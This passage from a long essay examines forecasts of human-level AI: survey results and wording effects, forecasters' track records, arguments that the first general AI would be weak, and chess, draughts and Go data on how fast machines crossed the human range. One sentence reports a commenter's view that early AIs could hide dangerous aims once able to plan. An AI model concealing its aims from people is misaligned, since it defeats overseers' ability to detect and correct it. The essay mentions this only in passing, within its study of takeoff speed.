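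The technology publication Cybernews ran the other survey, questioning 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results in Romanian. Of those surveyed, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The median answer was therefore about 2029, the year Kurzweil predicted.

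This survey deserves much less weight than the larger ones. Its sample is small, and its definition of AGI is easier to meet. The system must do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training, but it does not have to cover every occupation or be cheap. The answers are also a little odd. Some 52.4% of the researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% thought it already existed or would within five years. At least 18% of the sample must have said both, so a fair number of people either expect a breakthrough very soon or did not think hard about the questions.

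### How the question changes the answer

In every AI Impacts survey, researchers have predicted that all occupations could be automated between 56 and 104 years later than all tasks. This is strange because occupations are made up of tasks, so it should be possible to automate all occupations no later than all tasks.

AI Impacts assigned people to the two questions at random, so the groups should not have differed in their opinions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. The second group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and only then gave a date for all occupations.

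Picturing a surgeon at work may remind people of difficulties that the words "every task" do not bring to mind. If so, the HLMI dates are too early. Or thinking about jobs may lead people to consider licences, unions and nervous patients, despite instructions to consider only what is feasible, in which case the dates for occupations are too late. Grace and colleagues also note that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science, but this difference seems too small to account for the 69-year gap.

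The 2016 answers are inconsistent even within the sequence of questions about jobs. The median respondent expected an even chance of automating all occupations in 90 years, but an even chance of automating one of the last occupations in 100, although automating all occupations includes automating that one. Respondents also expected AI researchers to become replaceable in 50 years, ten years after they expected machines to be able to do every task, including AI research.

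Forecasts for the same event also change with the form of the question. AI Impacts gave half its respondents a probability and asked for the year, and gave the other half a year and asked for the probability. In 2016, respondents given probabilities predicted a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, while those given years predicted only a 30% chance within the same period. In 2023, respondents given probabilities predicted a 50% chance within 17 years, while those given years predicted a 50% chance within 34.

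The effects of question wording add up. In the 2016 survey, respondents who were asked for the probability of high-level machine intelligence within twenty years said 10%, while those asked the same about full automation of occupations said 0.01%. Taken literally, the two groups differed by a factor of a thousand on nearly the same event.

The familiar figure of 2047 also depends on the analysts' choices. Each person supplies three points, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through each person's points, averages the curves, and takes the year when the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging depend on judgement. In the 2016 survey, taking the median answer from people who were given probabilities and asked for years gave 2057, while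 the full procedure, applied to both halves of the respondents, gave 2061.

Researchers' answers from the same month of 2023 give 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116, depending on which researchers are counted and which question they answered. Any one of these years is nearly meaningless on its own. The change between surveys is more informative because AI Impacts repeated the same questions, flaws included. The dates for both tasks and occupations moved earlier after 2022. The spread is also informative. In 2016, AI Impacts found that researchers' forecasts varied enormously, yet more than half of the researchers thought they did not disagree much with the typical researcher.

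### Have the forecasts been any good?

Nobody can score a forecast of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) until it arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that experts have no track record on this question, however much they know about AI. The remaining evidence is indirect: how accurate forecasts of smaller advances have been, what patterns appear among the dates given for HLMI, and whether people revise those dates sensibly.

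In recent years, forecasts of smaller advances have mostly been too late. In 2022, researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, around 2027. A year later they said 2025. The careers charity 80,000 Hours judges in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that AI could perhaps already do this in 2023 and certainly could by 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a similar experience much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that the best model completes 80% of the time, based on how many hours they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the panel began its April 2026 round, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the round closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos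 model. In less than three weeks, the figure had risen by most of the amount that the experts expected over eight months.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous eighteen months. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, because developments they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Todd's own forecasts, published in March 2025, also underestimated progress.

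Researchers' forecasts are not always too late. Between 2016 and the later surveys, forecasts for 15 of 18 repeated tasks moved further into the future, and only three came closer. Forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants also moved later. The researchers surveyed in 2022 therefore thought the 2016 forecasts had been too early, and they seem to have been right about truck drivers. The recent errors all come from a period of unusually fast progress, mainly in software and language, and may not carry over to manual work.

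In *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used 95 dated predictions from several decades to test suspicions like the common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. More than a third of the predictions put AI between 15 and 25 years ahead of the time of writing. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to predictions that had already failed. If forecasters had really known how long AI would take, their typical estimate of the time remaining should have shrunk as the decades passed.

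The predicted wait for HLMI did shrink in the AI Impacts surveys, from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Only eight years passed between the first survey and the last, so researchers also moved the date itself 19 years earlier. That could be an overreaction to ChatGPT, but the date doesn't appear to be receding by a year every year.

A related suspicion is that forecasters choose a date just inside their own lifetimes so that they can expect to see it. Some of the famous forecasts fit. Turing would have been 88 in 2000, Good 84 in 2000, and Vinge 86 in 2030. Kurzweil, who hopes to live indefinitely with the help of technology, will be 81 in 2029. But Simon's forecast was for when he would be only 69, Moravec's for when he would be 62, and Legg's for his mid-fifties. Armstrong and Sotala compared predicted dates with forecasters' life expectancies in their larger collection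 of forecasts and found no cluster just before the expected death. The surveys also fit the theory poorly, since a median of 90 years for the automation of all occupations is longer than any published researcher can expect to live.

The old forecasts probably failed because Simon and his contemporaries had programs that could prove theorems and play draughts, and wrongly assumed the remaining abilities were about as hard. Today's forecasters have far more evidence about what machines can do, but they still have to guess how hard the remaining parts are.

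### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil's defenders often cite a success rate of 86%, which he calculated himself. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and marked 127 of them as correct or "essentially correct", a category that included some that were running a year or two late.

Other people have been less generous. Armstrong recruited volunteers to independently grade the predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They rated about 42% as true or weakly true and a similar share as false or weakly false, and could not decide about the rest. The failures included the prediction that people would dictate most text to a computer. A later group of volunteers graded the book's predictions for 2019 and marked more than half as simply false.

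The two grades for 2009 aren't directly comparable, since Kurzweil's list drew on more than one book. Predictions such as "computers are worn in clothing" can also be marked generously or harshly. Still, most of the gap probably comes from who did the marking, since the volunteers had no reputation at stake. Getting 42% of such specific predictions right ten years ahead is respectable, and many of the others described things that arrived later. The drop in accuracy from the 2009 predictions to the 2019 ones is more worrying for the 2029 forecast, which looked thirty years ahead when he wrote the book.

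A percentage like this also counts every prediction equally. Kurzweil gets as much credit for predicting portable computers, which followed from the falling price of chips, as he would for predicting a machine that understands a conversation. His 2029 date assumes that the software will take several years, and correct predictions about things like portable computers are weak evidence for that assumption.

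## Why would the first general AI be weaker than an ordinary person?

Forecasters who give a date for human-level AI rarely say how capable they expect it to be at first. Those who expect it to start out weak usually argue that technology improves in small steps, that thinking takes more computing power than early machines will have, or that a new mind needs years of teaching.

*The first AI probably won't be very smart*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong by a user called jpaulson, mainly argues, despite its title, that the first human-level AIs are unlikely to undergo an intelligence explosion. Jpaulson gives three reasons. Brains do so much computing that the first AIs will probably think slowly. A machine that can read its own program can't necessarily improve it, just as people can buy a copy of their own DNA sequence but nobody has used one to become a genius. Improvements also get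 harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Only the point about slow thinking concerns how capable the machine is at the start, since the other two are about what happens afterwards. Commenters also thought the DNA comparison was weak. A program could probably change its own code, whereas people cannot rewrite their own brains. DNA also holds the instructions for building a brain, not the program a brain runs.

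### Small steps

Worse versions of a technology normally come before better ones. One commenter on the post called it "borderline tautological" that the first AGIs would be significantly dumber than humans, and could hardly imagine anyone building a superhuman AGI before a chimp-level one.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik gives some evidence for this. Almost all past advances in AI were small. Even the evolution of humans from other primates was gradual, since no parents had a child vastly more intelligent than themselves. Tomasik also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI for nine years and never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another. In Hanson's experience, getting many details right mattered much more.

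Even a perfect design might start out weak. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal general intelligence, would take an astronomical amount of computing to run. Any working version has to be an approximation, and Tomasik expects its abilities to grow only as the approximations and the hardware improve.

Kurzweil has described progress in a similar way, although he doesn't expect a weak beginning. When the technology writer Kevin Kelly asked him for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that AI improves one level at a time. Each new level needs an exponential increase in computing power and in the complexity of the algorithms. Because engineers are making exponential progress on both, they can add levels at a steady rate. If so, people should see AI at each level below the human one for a while.

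In Alexander Kruel's interviews, the AI developer Monica Anderson gave an even chance that a program would understand language as well as a fourteen-year-old by 2018, and an even chance that AI would match humans at science and engineering by 2026. Her estimates leave eight years in which AI would be something like a teenager.

But the first stage can be very short. In his talk *Robots*, the roboticist Moravec notes that the largest animal nervous systems doubled in size about every fifteen million years, while the processing power of robots doubles every year or two. That is roughly ten million times faster. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, and at ten million times the speed, evolution from that point to modern humans would take about eight months. This is only an illustration, because engineers don't retrace evolution. They can also test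 their changes quickly. A commenter on the 2014 post pointed out that it would take years to find out whether an edit to human DNA had produced a cleverer person, while a programmer can often test a new version of a program the same day.

A chimp-level system might therefore exist for only a few months, as an unfinished version inside a company, and nobody would call it the first strong AI. The argument from small steps supports the expectation that something weaker will come first, but gives little reason to think the weak stage will last long enough for people to notice.

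Some commenters had a practical reason to care how long the weak stage would last. One argued that if the first AIs were only as clever as dogs, they could not think far enough ahead to hide dangerous aims, and people would have a chance to deal with the problem. This would work only if the weak stage lasted a good while and the machines were weak at planning and deception in particular, not just at tasks such as housework.

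### Slow thinking

Jpaulson's evidence for slow thinking is a 2013 simulation of a network of nerve cells, which Japanese and German researchers ran on the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer. The computer needed 40 minutes (2,400 seconds) to simulate one second of activity, so jpaulson concluded that such an "AI" would think 2,400 times slower than a person.

The simulated network had 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), an announcement by the research institute RIKEN, describes this as 1% of the brain's network. If the time needed grows in proportion to the size of the network, simulating a whole brain on the same machine would be another 100 times slower, or 240,000 times slower than a living brain.

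The 1% figure is itself uncertain. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and 1.73 billion is 2% of that. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of 100 trillion synapses for the whole brain, and 10.4 trillion is just over 10% of that.

| How the share is measured | Share of the brain simulated | Slowdown for a whole brain | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|
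| RIKEN's own figure | 1% | 240,000 times | 2.8 days |
| By neurons | 2% | 119,000 times | 33 hours |
| By synapses | 10.4% | 23,000 times | 6.4 hours |

Synapses are probably the best guide, because much of the work lies in passing signals across them. But nobody knows exactly how many there are. RIKEN's 1% implies about a thousand trillion, ten times the number that Feng and colleagues use. The correct slowdown was therefore somewhere between 23,000 and 240,000, and jpaulson understated it by a factor of between ten and a hundred. At the slower end, a conversation that takes two people an hour would take 27 years. (The K computer could not have held a whole brain in any case, since this small part of one already needed about a petabyte of memory.)

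Simulations have since become much faster. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), Lu, Du and colleagues ran a network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. Simulating one second of activity took 65 to 119 seconds, depending on how often the neurons fired. At the faster speed, simulating an hour's conversation would take less than three days.

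However, none of these networks was a mind. RIKEN's researchers connected the simulated neurons at random to test the software and the computer, and did not expect to learn anything new about the brain. Lu and colleagues did better, using brain scans of one of the researchers to set up their network. The simulated blood-flow signals matched the real ones closely when he was resting, with an average correlation of 0.93, but the correlation fell to 0.53 when he looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were. The network also left out the changes in synapses that let a brain learn.

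Feng and colleagues ran a larger network in 2026, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, but its synapses never change either. They judged that biologists don't yet know enough to set the rules of learning for a whole brain. Leaving out learning also lets their software save computer memory by discarding each synapse's details and regenerating them from a random seed whenever a signal arrives, which works only if the synapse is the same every time. A person whose synapses never changed could not form a lasting memory.

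Another major reason for the slowness is that supercomputers suit the task poorly. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) simulated a small circuit from the brain's cortex faster than real time on a single ordinary computing node. A whole brain has to be spread over thousands of nodes, which must constantly exchange tiny messages. In the 2026 simulation the average message was 357 bytes, while the network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes. The computer sustained 24 million billion calculations a second, about 1% of its processors' theoretical maximum. A program designed for the machine could use much more of that capacity.

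It is also unclear how much detail a simulation needs. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* repeats a range that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave in 2008, from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ calculations per second for one human brain. The K computer could do about 10¹⁶, according to Gizmodo. It could simulate a brain at ten times real speed if the low figure is right, but would need about three million years to simulate one second of brain activity if the high figure is right. This range is too wide to support any prediction about how fast the first AI will think.

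The main reply to jpaulson is that intelligence doesn't require simulating a brain. One commenter compared brain simulation to simulating a computer chip at the level of its silicon, which takes far more computing than running a program directly on the chip.

Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, shows how large the difference could be. He started with the retina, the patch of tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand fairly well what it does. It detects edges and movement in about a million tiny regions of the image, some ten times a second in each. From long experience with robot vision, Moravec knew that an efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection:

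1,000,000 regions × 10 detections × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry. Multiplying the retina's estimated processing rate by that ratio and rounding up gives 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second for the brain. By this estimate, the K computer had about a hundred times the power of a human brain in 2013, yet it simulated only 1% of one that year, at a tiny fraction of normal speed.

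Extrapolating from 0.02 grams of retina to the whole brain is risky, since the rest of the brain may do more computation per gram. Jpaulson reasonably replied to the commenter that nobody knew what algorithms the brain uses, and that programs that looked intelligent, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, all needed massive computing power. Even if a more efficient method exists, people may not find it first.

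Still, the brain is clearly inefficient at some things. Another commenter pointed out that a person takes minutes to multiply 3,967,274 by 18,574,819. Moravec thinks a few hundred neurons specially wired for arithmetic could do such a multiplication in milliseconds. The brain is more efficient at seeing and walking, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve them. A machine that ran its own algorithms might therefore be very fast at arithmetic and slow at finding its way across a room.

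The commenter jpaulson expected the first AI with human-level thought to run about 100 times slower than a person. If computing power doubled every 18 months, as another commenter assumed, the machine would reach a person's speed in ten years. Jpaulson objected that newer chips mostly had more processors running in parallel, and that each processor was no longer getting much faster. But neurons also work in parallel, so a program that worked like a brain could use the extra processors well.

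### Years of teaching

Turing thought the best way to build a thinking machine might be to write a program that imitated a child's mind and then educate it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 paper that proposed his test, he estimated that a program good enough to pass might need up to a thousand million binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years, provided they threw nothing away. He suggested the child program because he wanted a quicker method.

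Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped the mechanism would be easy to program. He proposed that researchers teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. His first guess was that teaching a machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

Laurent Orseau, whom Kruel interviewed in the early 2010s, thought people would know by 2025 that they had built a "core AGI". He expected it to need another five to twenty years of research, engineering and learning to reach human level in most domains, which means some time between 2030 and 2045. Eray Özkural, another researcher Kruel interviewed then, thought that even with the right program, adequate training could take about ten years. He estimated that an education in basic science would cost $10 million, a figure he called optimistic, and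 expected training to be the most expensive part of building an AI.

If they are right, a general AI could spend years knowing less than an ordinary adult. This is the best support for the claim that the first strong AI would resemble a very stupid human, but "stupid" is the wrong word. The machine would be more like a child, who knows little but learns quickly, than like an adult we call stupid, who has usually had plenty of time to learn. Özkural expected the machine to think and learn faster than an average person by the end of its education.

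Copying would shorten the weak stage for every machine after the first. Once one machine has learned physics, its owner can load what it learned into others, as Kurzweil did with speech recognition. Moravec expects "mass-produced, fully educated robot scientists" by 2050. But copying can't help the first machine, because no earlier machine has an education to copy.

Its builders can also save time by having many machines gather experience at once and pool it. Moravec expected robots to help in this way with the simulated worlds from which later robots would learn. A thousand robots working for a week would collect about nineteen years of experience. That may be worth less than nineteen years in one life, since some skills, such as playing the piano, take many lessons that build on one another.

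The builders also decide when to show the machine to others. Companies train language models before customers use them, so the public might never see an AI at the childish stage.

### Stages, animals and house cats

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall named several stages he expected AI to go through in his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. "Hypohuman" AI is below the human level, "diahuman" AI is passing through the human range, "epihuman" AI is somewhat above it, and "hyperhuman" AI is far above it.

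Hall preferred "diahuman" to "human-equivalent" because machines already played chess better than people but could not yet match them at reading and writing. He used the word mainly for a phase in AI's development, and secondarily for individual machines. He thought AI was just entering this phase in 2007, and compared the programs of the time to people who learn poorly and can do only simple jobs for which someone has trained them. This comparison is close to the claim that the first strong AI would resemble a very stupid human, but Hall was describing existing machines that were not general. He expected machines later in the phase to decide for themselves what they needed to learn.

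In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec describes four generations of "universal robots", which he compares to animals. Each generation has far more computing power than the last.

| Generation | Instructions per second | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 billion | Lizard | Carries out programs for simple chores, but cannot adapt |
| Second | 100 billion | Mouse | Learns from success and failure |
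| Third | 5 trillion | Monkey | Rehearses its actions in a simulation of the world |
| Fourth | 100 trillion | Human | Reasons abstractly and generalises |

He expected the lizard robot by 2010 and the human one by 2040. The last step, from monkey to human, requires a twentyfold increase in computing power, or a little over four doublings. If power doubles every year or two, the monkey robot would arrive four to nine years before the human one.

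Moravec's plan has no stage at which robots resemble a stupid human. Engineers would make the fourth generation of robots by adding powerful reasoning programs, descended from the theorem provers and expert systems of his day, to a robot that already understood the world as well as a monkey. He was sure that these robots, once educated, would outperform people at everything. Their reasoning would be strong from the beginning because computers were already good at it, while physical common sense would take decades to develop.

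The predicted date for the first stage has kept moving later. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, thought a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make reptile-like machines possible. In 1999 he gave the date as 2010, and in the later talk as 2020. Computing power kept growing throughout, so a shortage of it was probably not the main reason for the delay.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also expects animal-level AI first. In a February 2023 post quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, he wrote that researchers would have to reach cat-level and dog-level AI before human-level AI, and were nowhere near either. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he calls his goal "advanced machine intelligence", meaning the kind found in animals and humans, and adds that it need not be at the human level.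 He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in all domains.

LeCun thinks today's machines mainly lack a world model, which predicts the state of the world that will follow from its present state and a possible action. A machine with a good one could predict the results of different series of actions and choose one that leads to its goal, as a cat presumably does before jumping onto a shelf. Learning such a model from video is much harder than learning from text, because a program can give a probability to every possible next word but not to every possible next frame. LeCun's solution is to have the machine ignore the details it can't predict and predict the rest.

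According to The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast interview, LeCun considers dog-level intelligence the hardest problem in AI, harder than human-level intelligence. His view gives less support than it first appears to the claim that the first general AI would be weak. If most of the difficulty lies in reaching the level of a dog, AI could take a very long time to get there and then advance quickly to human level.

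LeCun's comparison also covers only some abilities. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that in 2026 he still argued that no machine can do what a ten-year-old child or a house cat can do. In the same talk, he accepted that language models pass exams and write emails. By his standard, those models rank below a cat only because he counts understanding the physical world and leaves out skills like passing exams.

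### Is there a ladder at all?

In a 2017 essay, Kelly objects to the idea of levels of intelligence. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, but nobody has a measurement that would settle the order. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human can do, and a pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than people are.

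Kelly doesn't think people have general intelligence. He sees the human mind as specialised, having evolved to keep one species alive on one planet. LeCun agrees, and points out that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. Kelly also expects engineers to face trade-offs, as with a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs fairly well but none very well. He says that after two hundred years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

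The trade-offs suggest only that a general AI would be weaker than specialised machines. It could lose to the best chess program every time and still beat every human player. The trade-offs would have to weaken the first general AI a great deal to make it less capable than an ordinary person.

If one mind does better than another at every task, people can reasonably call it smarter, however many dimensions intelligence has. Calling the comparison "meaningless" therefore also goes too far. An ordinary adult does better than a very stupid one at nearly everything, so those two are easy to rank. When each mind is better at some tasks, as with the squirrel and its acorns, any overall ranking depends on how much weight someone gives to each task.

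The arguments for a weak beginning still hold against Kelly's objection if they are applied to one ability at a time. A machine will probably plan badly before it plans well, and it may need years of practice to become good with its hands. But those arguments do not show that it would be weak at everything at the same time. For example, it could be far better than humans at arithmetic before it could plan a week's meals.

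Suppose, for illustration, that ten abilities matter, and that each has an even chance of being below an ordinary adult's when the first general AI appears. The chance that all ten are below is one in two if the abilities rise together, but one in 1,024 if they are independent. The claim that the first general AI would resemble a very stupid human therefore depends on the abilities rising together, or starting so low that nearly all of them are still below an adult's when the machine can first attempt everything.

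## Is the distance from a stupid human to a genius short?

A well-known argument implies that if the first general AI were about as able as a very stupid person, it would not stay at that level for long, because the gap between a stupid person and a genius is tiny compared with the gaps below and above it. The argument began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI.

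### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky describes two diagrams from his lectures. The first shows intelligence as people meet it in everyday life, on a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. The second is a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein in that order near the left end, and Einstein right beside the village idiot. Yudkowsky imagines things such as a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet, far to the right.

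He puts the village idiot and Einstein close together because their brains are so alike. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein perhaps has a few small genetic improvements. The difference in design between the village idiot and a chimpanzee is far larger.

At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to the longer line, saying that Einstein should be way off to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had been reading science fiction about planet-sized minds from the age of twelve, though he admitted that science fiction is not evidence.

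The essay compares minds and gives no dates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the expert survey described earlier, turned the comparison into a forecast. In a TED talk quoted by CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to humanity's survival, he describes AI taking many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more still to reach the village idiot. "A few moments later", it is beyond the physicist Ed Witten. Bostrom compares AI's progress to a train that probably won't stop at Humanville station.

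Besides the diagram, this forecast relies on the assumptions that a small difference between two brains takes engineers little work to bridge, and that evolution's quick passage from apes to humans is evidence of this. It also assumes that AI moves along the line at a fairly steady speed, so that a short distance takes a short time.

### Similar brains and quick evolution

The shared brain parts are weak evidence that a stupid human and Einstein are close in intelligence, since mice also have a hippocampus and a cerebellum and are far less intelligent than either.

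Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, has another explanation for why similar brains can perform so differently. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so everybody carries some. A watch with one bent gear tooth keeps terrible time despite having almost the same design as a good watch, but that similarity doesn't make good watches easy to build. If people differ mainly in small faults of this kind, engineers can infer little from their similarity about how hard it is to get from one level to the other. An AI at the village idiot's level might improve quickly if it were a brilliant design with a few faults, but there is no particular reason to expect it to be one.

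Another argument uses brain size to predict that AI will pass quickly through the human range. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* concludes that the usual version of this argument "does not work in a straightforward way", although a more careful version might.

The blogger Scott Alexander relied more on evolution. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he pointed out that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only some tens of thousands of years to get from there to people with nuclear weapons. He proposed a "zoological IQ" based on evolutionary work and the complexity of the brain, on which nematode worms score 1, cows 90, chimps 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and modern humans 100. A machine that started at the level of a worm and gained two points a year would take more than 44 years to reach the level of a cow. It would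 reach the human level only five years later, and the step from chimp to human would take six months.

Alexander thought the hard design work might be over by the time brains reached the level of a cow's. He suspected that evolution then mostly made brains bigger, until heads could barely fit through the birth canal. Computers have no such limit, so a programmer might get from cow-level to human-level intelligence by raising the number of simulated neurons to 100 billion, and to superintelligence by raising it to a trillion.

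The step from spears to nuclear weapons is weak evidence that the distance is short. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least a hundred thousand years, so the people at both ends of that step had much the same brains but had learned different things from earlier generations. The step from apes to humans is better evidence, because brains did change. But evolution's speed depends on how strongly it favours intelligence at the time, so a step that took longer was not necessarily harder.

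### Two scales with different answers

Alexander works through the argument with numbers in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), and warns that they are only an illustration. On his preferred scale, a rat scores 30, a chimp 60, the village idiot 90, an average person 98 and Einstein 100. He compares it with a scale that spreads people out much more. On both scales, the machine is as smart as a rat in 2020 and gains two points a year.

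| | Score, humans close together | Year reached | Score, humans spread out | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 30 | 2020 | 10 | 2020 |
| Chimpanzee | 60 | 2035 | 30 | 2030 |
| Village idiot | 90 | 2050 | 60 | 2045 |
| Average person | 98 | 2054 | 100 | 2065 |
| Einstein | 100 | 2055 | 200 | 2115 |

(Alexander's own dates for the spread-out scale are five years later from the chimpanzee onwards, which seems to be a slip in the arithmetic. It doesn't affect the time between the village idiot and Einstein.)

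With humans close together, the machine goes from village idiot to Einstein in five years. By 2060 it is as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the idiot. With humans spread out, the same journey takes 70 years, and the machine doesn't get equally far beyond Einstein until 2185. The animals and people come in the same order on both scales, and the machine improves at the same speed. Only the spacing has changed:

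years from A to B = (score of B − score of A) ÷ points gained per year

Nearly everyone accepts the order, but the order doesn't fix the gaps. The conclusion therefore rests on the choice of scale.

Alexander puts humans close together because evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimps, about five million to get from chimps to humans, and no time at all to get from an average person to Einstein, who was a product of ordinary variation. But his scores don't follow this rule. The gaps from rat to chimp and from chimp to village idiot are both 30 points, although the first took evolution ten times as long. If the scores were proportional to years of evolution, the idiot would be only three points above the chimp, and the machine would reach that level in the middle of 2036 and equal Einstein at the same moment. That forecast follows the evolutionary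 argument more closely than 2055 does, though few people would take it seriously.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people could be comparing either the effort needed to design a mind or what that mind can achieve. The step from chimp to human is plainly far bigger than any step between humans in design effort, but this is less clear for achievements, since neither chimps nor village idiots make discoveries in physics. Yudkowsky replied that a biased measure, such as the number of times someone has invented general relativity, can make the gap between two people as large as you like. He wanted to compare whatever produces the achievements. That is reasonable, but a forecast of when AI will do a genius's work is about the achievements themselves.

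A scale is useful for forecasting only if AI moves along it at a predictable speed, and only AI's own record can show whether it does. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) counted both human evolution and the history of computer chess among the disputed evidence about how intelligence grows, but the two support opposite conclusions.

### How long computers took to cross the human range

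AI Impacts has estimated, for several tasks, how long AI took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. Chess has the best records. Players have Elo ratings, which are based on their results against one another. A beginner is rated about 800, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, the highest rating any person had achieved when AI Impacts made its estimate.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took 49 years to cross the human range, from 1957 to 2006. In 1957, a program probably had a rating of around 800, but this figure is shaky because it comes from a graph by Moravec, who gave no source for it. In 2006, a program called Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human rating before or since. Counting only to 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, gives 40 years, but winning one match doesn't prove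 that a program is stronger overall.

Chess programs went from a rating of 800 to 2902 in 49 years, a gain of about 43 points a year. At that rate, they would take about 16 years to get from beginner to average player (about 1500), 16 more to reach professional level (about 2200), and another 16 to pass the best player in the world. They then gained about 47 points a year until 2020. Chess therefore has the kind of scale that the argument depends on, one on which machines improved fairly steadily, and the chess equivalents of the village idiot and Einstein are far apart on it.

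Programs also spent almost no time below the human range. The first complete chess program, written in about 1957, seems to be the same one that played like a beginner. Bostrom's train would have had a long journey before Humanville and rushed through the station. In chess it set off from the station and took half a century to leave. (Chess may exaggerate this, because somebody who has just learned the rules plays about as badly as anyone can.)

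AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) estimates that the crossing took about 38 years, from roughly 1956 to 1994. Programs then took another 13 years to reach perfect play.

Both sides have used Go as evidence. Alexander used it in the FAQ as his example of sudden progress. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a head start of eleven stones. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later, in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time world champion, four games to one.

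*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) measures from beginner level instead. Programs probably passed that level before 1987, although the early records are poor. The paper's range ends in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, and a newer version then won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him. Crossing the whole range took more than thirty years. Both descriptions are accurate, but Alexander's six months began when programs were already far better than an ordinary player, so they cover only the last part of the range.

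AI Impacts (2020) has two shorter estimates, for the computer game StarCraft and for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Above the best human, 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best human, 2017 | more than 30 |
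| StarCraft | Beginner | High-level professional | about 20 |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

Some of the variation comes from where each measurement starts and ends. The range for photographs was much narrower, because untrained people already recognise most objects well and a trained labeller isn't the equivalent of Carlsen in chess. The StarCraft figure ends at professionals, not the best player. Progress in chess also had to wait for much of the hardware that later programs had from the start. Work on photographs, for example, began decades after work on chess, when computers were far more powerful.

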